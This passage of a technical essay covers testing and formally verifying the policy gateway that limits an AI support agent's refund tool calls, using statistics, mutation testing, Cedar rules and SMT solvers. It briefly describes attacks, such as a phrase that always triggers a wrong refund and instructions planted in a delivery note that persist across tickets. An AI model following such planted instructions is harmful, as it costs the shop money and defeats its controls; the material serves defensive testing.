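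The formula also gives a limit on how high the failure rate could be after a clean record:

1. Find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely.
2. Take logarithms: *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and might conclude that there was no risk. They give the rule for more than 30 cases. For fewer, the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) is better, and it gives the 45% for OBPE's five untouched tasks.

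| Runs without a failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 74% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.10% |

So even 3,000 clean runs leave room for one failure in 1,000.

*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many test runs would show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. It takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail. If a developer fixes the fault instead of running more tests, the count should start again, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

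Very high reliability would take impossibly long to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They also tried to predict reliability from how quickly the failure rate fell as programmers fixed bugs. For the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

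The shop needs less reliability. If it handles 1,000 tickets a day and will accept one wrong refund a year, it needs a failure rate below one in 365,000, which would take about 1.1 million test runs without a failure to establish. That would be expensive, but many copies of the agent can run at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very high reliability when a system receives inputs slowly and can be tested much faster than real time. For the shop, the assumptions behind the formula are a bigger obstacle than the number of runs.

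### When the bound stops applying

The rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* from a statistics textbook explains. The test tickets must also be a fair sample of the tickets the agent will receive.

An attacker breaks this last condition. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the agent propose a wrong refund, but honest customers use it in only one ticket in ten million. A random sample of 3,000 tickets would almost certainly not contain it, and the bound of one in 1,000 would be correct for honest customers. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every ticket and succeed every time. Even an attacker without such a phrase can keep trying. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds is about 95%.

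The probability also changes when the model does. Red Hat warns that a model update or a new prompt can change which tools an agent picks, even when the code hasn't changed. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to the same prompt, varying only the temperature setting, and found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. After any such change, the earlier clean runs no longer count towards *n*. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes more testing.

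It is also doubtful that the runs are independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the records of agents' runs violate this assumption. If a fault on the provider's servers affects every run on certain days, 3,000 runs on one good day are closer to a single observation than to 3,000 independent observations.

Real attacks may also take several steps, and what a clean test record shows then depends on what happens after a failed step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. The researchers then calculate how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer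 is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

Someone attacking the shop could keep progress this way, because an instruction planted in an order's delivery note is still there for the next ticket if the first one fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that each step is no easier in real use than in the test, an assumption the test doesn't check.

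### From texts to typed calls

The gateway gives the shop something it can test much more thoroughly. The refund rule never reads the ticket. It reads a typed call and the shop's records, and its three basic conditions depend on three comparisons:

- whether the order belongs to the ticket's customer (2 cases);
- whether the amount is below, equal to or above the order's price (3 cases);
- whether the amount is below, equal to or above the $100 cap (3 cases).

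That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 classes. The table has an example of each of the nine classes for a customer's own order.

| Amount | Below $100 | Exactly $100 | Above $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the price | $40 on a $60 order: allow | $100 on a $110 order: allow | $105 on a $110 order: deny |
| Equal to the price | $60 on a $60 order: allow | $100 on a $100 order: allow | $110 on a $110 order: deny |
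| Above the price | $70 on a $60 order: deny | $100 on a $60 order: deny | $600 on a $60 order: deny |

The other nine classes have the same amounts and prices, but the order belongs to someone else, so the right answer is always to deny. The shop can write one test for each class and run all 18 whenever the policy changes.

Whichever of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible tickets the agent reads, any refund it proposes with a valid order number and amount falls into one of these 18 classes. An attacker can influence which class a call falls into but can't add a new one. Changing the model or its temperature doesn't add classes either, so the shop doesn't have to repeat these tests after a model update. The shop also doesn't have to test each of the million possible orders of calls, because earlier calls affect the decision only through the stored total of refunds, which adds one more comparison.

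Other conditions add more classes, but the number stays manageable. The dispute flag can be true, false or missing, which turns 18 classes into 54. If each of the other three tools has a single yes-or-no condition, they add only six classes in total.

Xiong and colleagues found a similar difference in real agents. Existing tests generally covered code that checks a limited set of values, such as guards on tool calls, better than code that handles open-ended values or coordinates several agents. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of listing inputs for the less-covered code.

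One test per class is enough only if the policy makes just these comparisons. If someone had added an exception that allows any refund of exactly $37.12, all 18 tests would still pass. Dijkstra's point applies here too, so the shop has to read the rule as well as test it. For a rule this small, it could even try every input. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on Dijkstra's conclusion, points out that trying every input proves a function correct if the number of inputs is finite. With amounts and prices up to $1,000 in whole cents and two cases for ownership, there are about 20 billion combinations, which would take less than six hours to check at a million decisions a second.

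The classes also come from the rule as written, which may miss an important distinction. For example, a refund of minus $60 falls into the same class as a refund of $40 on a $60 order. The shop relies on the connector to reject the negative refund, so the connector needs its own tests for negative amounts, wrong types and failed lookups.

The 18 tests also can't show whether a permitted call was the right one. The agent might refund $60 for a kettle that works, refund $40 when it should have refunded $60, or ignore a valid complaint. To find out how often this happens, the shop still has to run the real model on sample tickets, which gives only a statistical estimate. But the gateway caps the loss from each mistake at $100, so the shop can accept a much weaker result. About 300 runs without a mistake would put the rate of wrong refunds below 1% for ordinary customers, as long as the model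 stays the same.

Finally, the tests cover only calls that reach the gateway. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 had several routes to similar powers, where a control on one route might miss another. The study flagged these as places to investigate and did not confirm that any was a security hole.

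## Testing the policy and the code that enforces it

Refund calls fall into a small number of classes, so the shop can test its refund limits without running a language model. It writes the tool calls itself, including calls the agent should never make, and sends them through the software that will handle real ones. The shop will find it harder to know whether those calls would reveal any mistakes in the rules or in the code that enforces them. Access-control researchers have been measuring how well test calls reveal such mistakes since 2006.

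### Sending chosen calls through the real path

The quickest test sends a typed request straight to Cedar and checks that it returns the right decision. This skips the agent's host, the connector and the gateway, which could also have faults. To include them, the shop can replace only the model with a scripted stand-in that proposes a forbidden call. Tigera's *How to Stub LLMs for AI Agent Security Testing and Governance* recommends this because real models are trained to behave well, which makes it hard to get one to propose a harmful call on demand.

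A test of the ownership limit would go like this:

1. Set up test copies of the host, gateway, connector and policy. Fill a test database with known customers and orders, and replace the payment service with a program that only records the requests it receives.
2. Script the stand-in model to propose a $40 refund on order 913, which cost $240 and belongs to customer 52.
3. Start the agent on a ticket from customer 17, with a token for that ticket. The host reads the scripted call and sends it to the gateway as usual.
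4. Check the decision, the effect on the payment service and the gateway's record of the call.
5. Repeat the test with a refund that the policy should allow.

In Python, steps 2 to 4 might look like this:

```python
def test_refund_on_another_customers_order(shop):
    call = {"order_id": "913", "amount": 40.00}
    shop.model.will_call("issue_refund", call)
    shop.run_ticket(customer="17")

    [entry] = shop.gateway.log            # exactly one record
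    assert entry.decision == "deny"
    assert entry.arguments == call        # nothing lost on the way
    assert shop.payments.received == []   # no money moved
```

A test of the ownership condition needs a refund amount within both money limits, such as $40, so that only that condition can stop the refund. The planted line in the earlier example was for a $240 refund, which is also over the $100 cap, so the gateway would refuse it even if someone had deleted the ownership condition. Cedar's response wouldn't reveal the deletion, because Cedar lists no rule when it refuses a call by default.

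The test checks the payment service as well as the decision because a gateway could receive the answer "deny" and forward the call anyway. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate for shell commands by comparing a directory before and after each command ran. When nothing consulted the gate, 25 of the 65 commands had effects they should not have had, which the gate's decisions alone would not have shown. When the program that ran the commands consulted the gate first, none had such effects, and the gate blocked no harmless command.

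Step 5 is necessary because a gateway that refuses everything would pass every test that a forbidden call is blocked. Jing therefore added a permitted action to each set of deliberately bad inputs. In the shop example, a $60 refund on order 882 should reach the payment stand-in exactly once, with the amount unchanged.

The shop can run these tests after every change to the policy or the code. Tigera warns that if a model provider changes the format of its tool calls, the scripted tests will still pass while the live agent breaks. A few tests with the real model would catch that.

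### Measuring how much of a policy the tests reach

In *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies* (2006), Martin, Xie and Yu adapted coverage measures from software testing to XACML, an older policy language. An XACML rule has a target, which specifies the users, resources and actions it applies to, and may also have a condition. In Cedar, the target corresponds to the part in brackets after `permit`, and the condition to the `when` part.

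- **Rule coverage** is the share of rules whose target matches at least one test request.
- **Condition coverage** is the share of condition outcomes that the tests produce. Each rule's condition can be true or false, so a policy with *n* rules has 2*n* outcomes.

The "condition" here is the whole `when` part, however many comparisons it contains.

These measures are good at finding untested parts of a policy. Martin and colleagues applied them to a system for reviewing conference papers, which came with 11 hand-written test requests. The requests did not test four of the system's 15 rules, including the one that lets the chair read papers.

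High coverage is weaker evidence that the tests would find a fault. To measure how well tests find faults, the researchers used mutants, which are copies of a policy with one small deliberate fault each. A test kills a mutant if the mutant and the original policy produce different results for that test. The **mutation score** is the fraction of mutants killed.

The 2006 study generated 50 random requests for each of ten policies. The requests reached every rule in eight of the ten but killed only 51.8% of mutants on average. The researchers then removed requests that added no coverage, which made the test sets 92% smaller on average. The smaller sets had the same coverage but killed only 42.1% of mutants.

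Choosing requests more carefully can expose more policy faults. A year later, in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, Martin and Xie switched each rule in turn between permit and deny, then used a tool to find a request that got different decisions from the original and changed policies. On average, fewer than six such requests per policy killed 59% of mutants, while 50 random requests killed 47%.

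No test can kill an equivalent mutant, which differs from the original but gives the same answer to every request, so a score below 100% doesn't always mean that tests are missing. This may partly explain why the tests killed fewer than 11% of the mutants that changed how a policy resolves conflicts between rules. Cedar avoids that kind of mistake because it combines rules in a fixed way.

Most of these mutants changed a whole rule or condition. Martin and Xie also wanted finer mutants, and the refund rule shows why those are useful.

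### Five mutants of the refund rule

Suppose the shop has two tests for the original `permit` rule, which checks ownership, price and the $100 cap. Both tests use the customer's own $60 order. A $20 refund should be allowed and a $150 refund should be denied.

The rule applies to both requests, so rule coverage for this rule is 100%. Its condition is true for the first request and false for the second, so condition coverage is also 100%. The two tests nevertheless miss all five of these mutants:

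| Mutant | Why the two tests miss it | Test that kills it | Right answer | Mutant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership condition deleted | Both refunds are on the customer's own order | $20 on another customer's $60 order | Deny | Allow |
| Price limit deleted | $150 is still over the $100 cap | $80 on a $60 order | Deny | Allow |
| $100 cap deleted | $150 is still over the $60 price | $150 on a $200 order | Deny | Allow |
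| "At most the price" becomes "less than the price" | Neither refund equals the price | $60 on a $60 order | Allow | Deny |
| "At most $100" becomes "less than $100" | Neither refund is $100 | $100 on a $200 order | Allow | Deny |

The first two tests have a mutation score of zero out of five. Adding the other five tests raises the score to five out of five, while both coverage figures stay at 100%.

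A request kills a mutant with a deleted condition only if it fails that condition and meets all the others. The $150 refund on a $60 order breaks two limits, so either limit can be deleted without changing the decision. A refund kills a mutant that changes "at most" to "less than" only if it equals the limit exactly. A $100 refund on a $100 order would kill this kind of mutant for both limits, but a failure wouldn't show which comparison was wrong.

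Martin and colleagues also mention a stricter measure, which requires tests to cover every combination of outcomes for the separate comparisons. The refund rule has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Covering all eight would kill the three mutants with deleted conditions but might miss the other two, because the measure doesn't require testing a refund exactly at a limit. The seven tests here belong to seven of the 18 input classes described earlier, so a shop that tests every class would kill all five mutants.

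These mutants resemble real mistakes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that policies a model wrote from a single prompt left out the status condition in 44% of the rules that needed one. The "less than" mistake appeared earlier in AWS's example of a $500 limit.

The `forbid` rule for disputed orders needs its own test. The existing tests cover the rule because it applies to every refund, but its condition has been false in all of them. Across both rules, the tests have produced three of the four possible condition outcomes, or 75%. A $40 refund on a disputed $40 order produces the fourth. It also kills a mutant with the whole `forbid` rule deleted.

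Later changes to a policy can make a mutant harder to kill. Once the shop limits refunds to the order named in the ticket, deleting the ownership condition will usually change nothing, because that order belongs to the ticket's customer. The condition then matters only if the ticket system stores the wrong order. The shop should keep it for that case, and can test it with a ticket from customer 17 that names customer 52's order.

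### A rule that nobody wrote

The shop's tests now have full coverage and kill every mutant in the table. The policy would still allow a refund of minus $20 on customer 17's $60 order because, like the earlier negative refund, it meets all three conditions.

Coverage can't reveal this mistake because it counts only the rules that someone wrote. The five mutants can't reveal it either, because each one changes an existing condition, and the original policy has no condition that would stop a negative refund.

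The payment service might reject the request, or it might charge the customer $20. The request could also get around the limit on total refunds. Suppose the agent has already refunded the full $60. If the payment service ignores the request but the shop's records still subtract $20, the stored total falls to $40. The gateway would then allow another $20 refund, and the customer would receive $80 for a $60 order.

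The connector is supposed to reject negative amounts, so the shop should test this by sending one through the full path. The shop can also add `context.amount > 0` to the policy in case the connector fails. A test with a refund of exactly $0 would kill both a mutant that deletes this condition and one that changes `>` to `>=`.

Tests derived from a policy tend to share its gaps. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into access rules and checks those rules with tests derived from the policies' sentences. When the researchers added a random unwanted permission, the tests missed it because no sentence mentioned it. The researchers found this gap only by running mutants, and then fixed the checker. Kohl and colleagues similarly point out that tests based on the structure of an agent's code can't detect that a feature is missing.

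A tool that generates requests can't supply the right answers either. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) notes that an administrator still has to inspect the answers, because the tool works from the current policy, including its mistakes. If the shop ran its own policy to fill in the expected answers, it would record "allow" as the right answer for minus $20.

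Somebody has to work out what the policy should forbid, because even a solver that checks a property for every possible request needs someone to state the property first. Ravindran and Deochake recommend test scenarios written by independent authors, along with rule coverage and mutation tests. At the shop, a colleague who hasn't read the Cedar rules could write tests from the limits as the shop originally stated them. For each argument, the colleague could try a negative number, zero, a very large number, the wrong type and a missing value. These tests would have found the negative refund, but they don't guarantee that the policy contains every rule it needs.

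### Testing the connector

The seven refund tests should run twice, once directly against the policy and once as raw calls through the whole path. The direct tests are faster and show whether a fault is in the rules. The raw calls can catch mistakes in the connector.

For example, if the connector does not convert dollars to cents, the direct tests still pass because they supply amounts in cents. Sent as a raw call, however, an $80 refund on a $60 order reaches the policy as 80 against a price of 6000. The policy allows it, so the test fails and exposes the error. Similarly, if the connector takes the ticket's customer from the order record instead of the token, the raw call for another customer's order goes through and the test fails.

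The test database needs the same column names as the live one. If a developer renames `disputed` only in the live database, the tests will pass while Cedar ignores the `forbid` rule in real use.

The shop should also test what happens when something breaks:

| Situation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The decision point is down | Refuse |
| The order database doesn't answer | Refuse |
| The order has no `disputed` field | Refuse |
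| The order number doesn't exist | Refuse |
| Two $60 refunds on one $60 order arrive together | Allow one, refuse the other |

In each case, the test should check the payment stand-in as well as the gateway's answer.

Mutation testing, which makes small changes to the gateway's code and checks whether the tests catch them, can show whether these tests are good enough. Jing made 50 such changes to the shell gate's decision code, and the tests caught 46. The gate had already passed all 61 cases in the main test table, so the tests would otherwise have looked complete. Three of the four uncaught changes revealed cases the tests lacked, such as a file path that goes through a symbolic link (a file that points to another).

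In an earlier round, six of Jing's mutants changed the gate's recorded reason for a decision but not the decision itself, so tests that compared only decisions could not detect them. Five of the six failed once the tests compared reasons too. The shop needs correct reasons because the agent uses them to choose its next step and staff use them to investigate complaints.

Whether the tests caught the fourth surviving mutant depended on the test data. When Jing deleted one file from the test directory, the tests caught that mutant too, and the score rose from 92% to 94%. The shop should therefore restore its test database to the same state before each run, or it won't know whether a change in the score comes from the code or the data.

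### Comparing checks that should agree

The shop plans to check total refunds in both the gateway and the payment records system. It can send the same calls to both and look for disagreements, which is called differential testing. Nobody has to work out the right answer to each call first, so the shop can generate thousands of calls.

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) used this method on Oathpost, which can check an agent's calls in a wrapper, an MCP gateway, a network proxy or a hook. All four consult the same decision point. Shaw built both Oathpost and the tests, so the results don't indicate how other systems would perform.

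The main experiment used 1,540 cases. Software generated 1,360 of them, many with unusual values such as huge numbers and odd spellings of addresses. Shaw compared the other three positions with the wrapper on the decision, the result of every rule and several other fields.

| Position | Cases compared | Differences | Cases it could not carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 0 | 1,195 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 |
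| Hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 |

In total, 1,865 comparisons per run showed no difference. The hook's other five cases came from a defect where it never queried the decision point, which only the generated cases exposed.

A position can't carry a case if it has no way to pass on something the case depends on, such as the network address the call is going to. The last column is a reason for caution, because the gateway could not carry 78% of the cases and the hook could not carry 77%, so their perfect agreement covers less than a quarter of the test set. Most of the gap came from how Shaw configured the tests. With a different configuration, the gateway might carry 878 of its missing cases and the hook 857 of its own.

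Operators can make the same configuration mistake. When a call reached Oathpost's decision point without a destination, any rule about permitted destinations counted as "not applicable" and didn't block the call. An operator could deploy a list of permitted destinations behind a gateway that doesn't supply each call's destination, and have no control over destinations. For every rule it relies on, the shop should have at least one test in which that rule blocks a call at the position where the shop actually runs it.

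### What the decision alone can hide

Shaw also broke the interception code on purpose to see whether the tests would detect the faults. One fault removed a call's arguments before the request reached the decision point. It affected 217 test cases, and in 97 of them the decision and the other results didn't change. The tests detected the fault in those 97 cases only because they also compared the request the decision point received with the call the agent had made.

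The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose the connector loses the refund amount, and a test proposes a refund on another customer's order. The right answer is "deny" whatever the amount is, so the decision looks correct. The test above would catch the lost amount because it compares `entry.arguments` with `call`.

The tests detected every deliberate fault of this kind that could have had an effect, but Shaw had designed the tests and the faults together. Small automatic changes to the interception code were a harder test, and 73 of 149 went undetected. Some of these had no effect on the code's behaviour or were in code that the tests never reached. Others revealed real gaps in the tests. For instance, the gateway could stop reporting on whose authority a call was made, and the standard tests would still pass.

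As a further safeguard, Oathpost's decision point evaluates each request with two policy engines, one written in Python and the other based on Open Policy Agent, and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. Shaw made 350 mutants of the engines and the code they share, and 343 of them loaded.

| Result | Mutants | Share of those that loaded |
|---|---|---|
| The engines disagreed on at least one case | 228 | 66% |
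| An engine or the policy compiler failed | 17 | 5% |
| Only a change to the call's arguments differed | 7 | 2% |
| Only a hand-written answer revealed the fault | 5 | 1% |
| No test noticed | 86 | 25% |

Shaw didn't remove equivalent mutants, so the 25% is an upper limit on the share of these faults that the tests missed.

Comparing the answers of Oathpost's two engines can miss faults in the helper code that both use to interpret network addresses and file paths, because such a fault can change both answers in the same way. Five mutants were revealed only by a hand-written answer, and all five were in this shared code. Another 38 of its 108 mutants survived every test.

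The shop could have the same problem if the gateway and the payment records system used one shared function to convert dollars to cents. A mistake in that function could make both accept the same wrong refund. So although generated comparisons are useful for finding disagreements, the shop also needs some tests with answers that a person has worked out by hand.

### How well existing projects test these checks

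In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 places where the code around the model branches on the model's output, drawn from the ten open-source agents they studied. They counted a place as fully covered if the project's own tests exercised every branch.

| Kind of choice | Fully covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy guards | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Handling tool calls | 63 of 165 | 38% |
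| Recovering from errors | 9 of 51 | 18% |
| Orchestration | 14 of 98 | 14% |

Orchestration determines what an agent does next or which agent takes over. The researchers sorted each choice in several ways, so the categories in the table can overlap.

Policy guards did best, although 30 is a small sample. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because a test can easily replace the policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" once and "deny" once. Such a test covers both outcomes and shows that the agent obeys the answer, but it would pass even if the real policy allowed everything. Orchestration is harder to test because the choice often depends on a long series of earlier steps, which the test has to recreate.

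The mutation scores were lower than the coverage figures. On average, the projects' tests killed 34% of mutants in code that depends on the model's output, with a range from 4% to 71%. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, so catching them would require more tests. Another 26% survived even though tests ran the code containing them, which means the existing tests need better checks.

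Kimi Code, a coding agent, had the highest score. Its developers had built reusable testing tools, including scripted models, functions that produce valid model replies and local servers that imitate outside services. The other projects scored lower even though they used stand-ins for the model too, so a stand-in also has to be easy to set up for many different situations. The shop could get most of this benefit by building its test ticket, token, database and payment stand-in once and reusing them in every test.

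The tests should also check that secrets stay out of the record. Browser Use, an agent that operates websites, hides passwords and other secrets before it saves a history of its actions. The researchers found that its code missed secrets inside nested lists, so they stayed readable in the saved file. The shop could put a made-up card number in a test ticket and check that it doesn't appear in the gateway's log.

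Testing only whether an agent completes its tasks misses many permission faults. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 mutants of ten systems in which several agents share the work. In one of these systems, an airline's question-answering agent must not use the tool that changes seat bookings. If someone removes that restriction, the agent still answers customers' questions correctly, so a test that checks only the answers will pass.

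Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared three ordinary kinds of test suite: a developer's quick checks, a random selection and tests of whole tasks. When detection was judged by whether a forbidden tool call occurred, the best of the three caught 56% of the mutants. Removed restrictions were the hardest to detect, and the three suites caught between 19% and 28% of them. In this experiment, removing a restriction did not by itself make the tool usable, so successful tasks showed no sign of the change. As an upper limit for comparison, the researchers included a fourth suite with a test for every permission, restriction and handover. It caught all the mutants that counted towards its score.

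The shop has few enough rules to do the same. For each limit, it needs a scripted call that breaks only that limit, such as reading customer 52's order or emailing an address that isn't on file. Ordinary sample tickets are unlikely to produce those calls, even if the shop runs many of them.

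## Proving what a policy permits

Tests check only the calls that someone chose. Even a test for each of the 18 refund classes would miss an exception for refunds of exactly $37.12. A solver can rule out such exceptions without running any calls. Software translates the policy into a logical formula in which the amount, the price and the other facts are unknowns, then adds a statement that the request breaks a given limit. The solver either finds values that make the whole formula true, which describe a request that the policy permits despite the limit, or proves that no such values exist.

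Most tools use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a search over true and false values with rules for particular kinds of data, such as whole numbers and text.

### Can the agent refund more than $100?

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the support agent can ever refund more than $100 in one call. Let *a* be the refund and *p* the order's price, both in cents. Three other facts are true or false: the order belongs to the ticket's customer (*own*), the ticket names that order (*named*), and the customer has disputed the payment (*disputed*). With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the policy permits a refund when this is true:

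```
allowed = own ∧ named ∧ (a ≤ p) ∧ (a ≤ 10000) ∧ ¬disputed
```

The formula leaves out the conditions on negative amounts and earlier refunds, which don't affect the answer here. The solver looks for values that make `allowed ∧ (a > 10000)` true. None exist for any customer, order or price, because *a* would have to be both at most 10000 and more than 10000. Trying every combination of amount and price up to $1,000 would have taken hours and left higher prices unchecked.

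Now suppose a manufacturer recalls a batch of kettles. A customer who complains about one kettle may have bought others, so the shop adds a second `permit` rule for batch refunds. It covers any recalled order that belongs to the customer, whether or not the ticket names it:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.recalled &&
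  resource.customer == principal.ticket_customer &&
  context.amount <= resource.price
};
```

The author forgot the $100 cap. A request needs only one `permit` rule, so the two rules join with ∨, meaning "or":

```
ordinary = own ∧ named ∧ (a ≤ p) ∧ (a ≤ 10000)
batch    = own ∧ recalled ∧ (a ≤ p)
allowed  = (ordinary ∨ batch) ∧ ¬disputed
```

The ordinary rule still contradicts *a* > 10000, but the batch rule doesn't. One solution is *a* = 10001 and *p* = 10001, with *own* and *recalled* true and *disputed* false. This counterexample is a refund of $100.01 on a recalled order that cost $100.01, and the shop can add it to its tests.

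Adding the cap to the batch rule would fix this mistake, but the next `permit` rule could repeat it. A `forbid` rule is safer:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { context.amount > 10000 };
```

The formula becomes `(ordinary ∨ batch) ∧ ¬disputed ∧ ¬(a > 10000)`. It is false whenever *a* > 10000, whatever the first brackets contain, so the limit holds for any `permit` rule the shop adds later. The batch rule still works for recalled kettles that cost $100 or less, and staff can refund larger sums from their own accounts.

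A policy that refuses everything would also pass this check. The shop should therefore write a second small policy listing refunds that must go through, and have the solver check that the real policy permits all of them.

### From Margrave to Cedar

Researchers were analysing access policies this way before language-model agents existed. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool for analysing role-based policies written in XACML. Margrave translated each policy into a form of decision diagram, roughly a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision. Administrators could then check whether the policy had a stated property. They could also compare two versions of a policy without stating any property, which helped because many organisations had none written down.

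Amazon applied the idea to its cloud customers' policies in 2018. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, which turns those policies into formulas for an SMT solver. AWS now runs it a billion times a day, according to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026). Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so any property it proves does hold, but a violation it reports may be one that no real request could cause.

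Cedar's designers also wanted to avoid such false alarms, so they left general loops out of the language. They still had to express the rule that a group can't contain itself, even indirectly. Stating that rule for every possible group can make a solver time out or return "unknown", so Cutler and colleagues state it only for a finite set of entities that the policy can refer to.

The solver may then return a counterexample in which some unrelated group contains itself. Torlak added a step that repairs these counterexamples, with a machine-checked proof that every counterexample the analysis reports describes valid data and a real violation. The proof assumes the solver is correct.

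Torlak used this framework to prove five analyses correct. They check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy permits everything another does, whether two are equivalent, and whether two have no permitted request in common. The shop could use the last one to answer its $100 question. It would write a second policy, never deployed, that permits agent refunds above $100 and nothing else, and check that the two policies don't overlap.

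The analyses were fast when Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications, each with 2 to 15 policies. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the longest full check, with 448 queries, took 7 seconds. The tool found two possible mistakes in each of three applications. These were rules that overlapped or duplicated others, so they are limited evidence of how often the tool would find a dangerous policy.

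### What Cedar Analysis checks

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit that developers can run on their own policies. The toolkit compares two versions of those policies and, for each kind of request, classifies the new version as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. Two versions are incomparable when each permits something the other refuses.

These comparisons can catch edits that look harmless. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone adds "and the quantity is over 200" to the exception. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though an extra condition looks stricter. The tool reports the new version as more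 permissive.

The shop added its batch rule to permit more refunds, so the rule would get the same label with or without its cap. To find a missing cap, the shop could compare the policy with a copy that also contains the $100 `forbid` rule. The copy will be less permissive if the original permits refunds above $100, and equivalent if it doesn't.

The toolkit also looks for problems within a single set of rules:

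| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| A `permit` rule that another already covers | A rule for refunds up to $50, when the same refunds are already permitted up to $100 |
| A condition that can never be true | The customer's tier must be both gold and platinum |
| A `permit` rule that a `forbid` rule cancels | Gold customers may get refunds under $100, but another rule forbids them refunds under $500 |
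| An action that no request can perform | Nobody wrote a `permit` rule for `send_email` |

AWS has built these checks into AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The policy feature has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator can describe a rule in ordinary English, and a model translates it into Cedar. Software generates a schema from the MCP tool descriptions and checks the rule against it. An analysis then checks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or can never apply, and the findings guide corrections. AWS says this makes the generated policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

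Rules that people write directly go through a similar check. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the platform analyses a new rule together with all existing ones and, under a strict setting, rejects it if there are any findings. AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode* also lists a setting that creates the rule regardless of findings.

Even the strict setting would probably accept the batch rule without its cap. The rule permits some requests and refuses others, and it doesn't duplicate or conflict with another rule, so it has none of the general faults the analysis checks for. To catch the missing cap, the shop itself has to ask about its $100 limit.

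### Whether the engine matches the proof

A proof about a formula helps only if the engine in the gateway makes the same decisions. Disselkoen and colleagues describe how Cedar's developers check this. The developers wrote a readable model of the language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The model has 1,673 lines, and the production code, written in Rust, a faster language, has 15,693. The developers proved properties of the model, such as that it denies requests by default and that a rule the validator accepts won't cause a type error.

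Differential testing, rather than a proof, checks that the Rust code matches the model, using millions of random policies, sets of data and requests. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day. Where code has no model, such as the code that reads policy files, the tests check a property directly, for example that writing out a policy and reading it back produces the same policy.

Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, and random testing found 21 in various parts of Cedar. Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the Rust code and Cedar's formal model. In some of these the model was wrong, for example when it rejected a valid IP address. Eight involved reading or formatting policies, and the other three let rules pass validation even though they could cause type errors.

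Proof and random testing missed different bugs. One bug made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The developers found it while trying to prove that the validator always finishes, but random tests were extremely unlikely to produce such an input. The paper lists nine bugs that the random tests missed, including a mistake in the operator that checks group membership.

Coverage was misleading here too. One generator's tests reached every line of the code they targeted, but many of its inputs tested only error handling. In another generator's output, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". The developers added a third generator that produced more varied expressions and cut that share to 9.7%.

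AWS uses the same approach for the analysis tools. Its developers rewrote Torlak's analyses in Rust for a production service and compare the results with those of the Lean versions every day.

### Proof and testing on the same four faults

The solver reads the policy and the schema. Scripted tests can run the connector, the gateway and a stand-in for the payment service as well. The two methods therefore find different faults:

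| Fault | Solver | Scripted tests |
|---|---|---|
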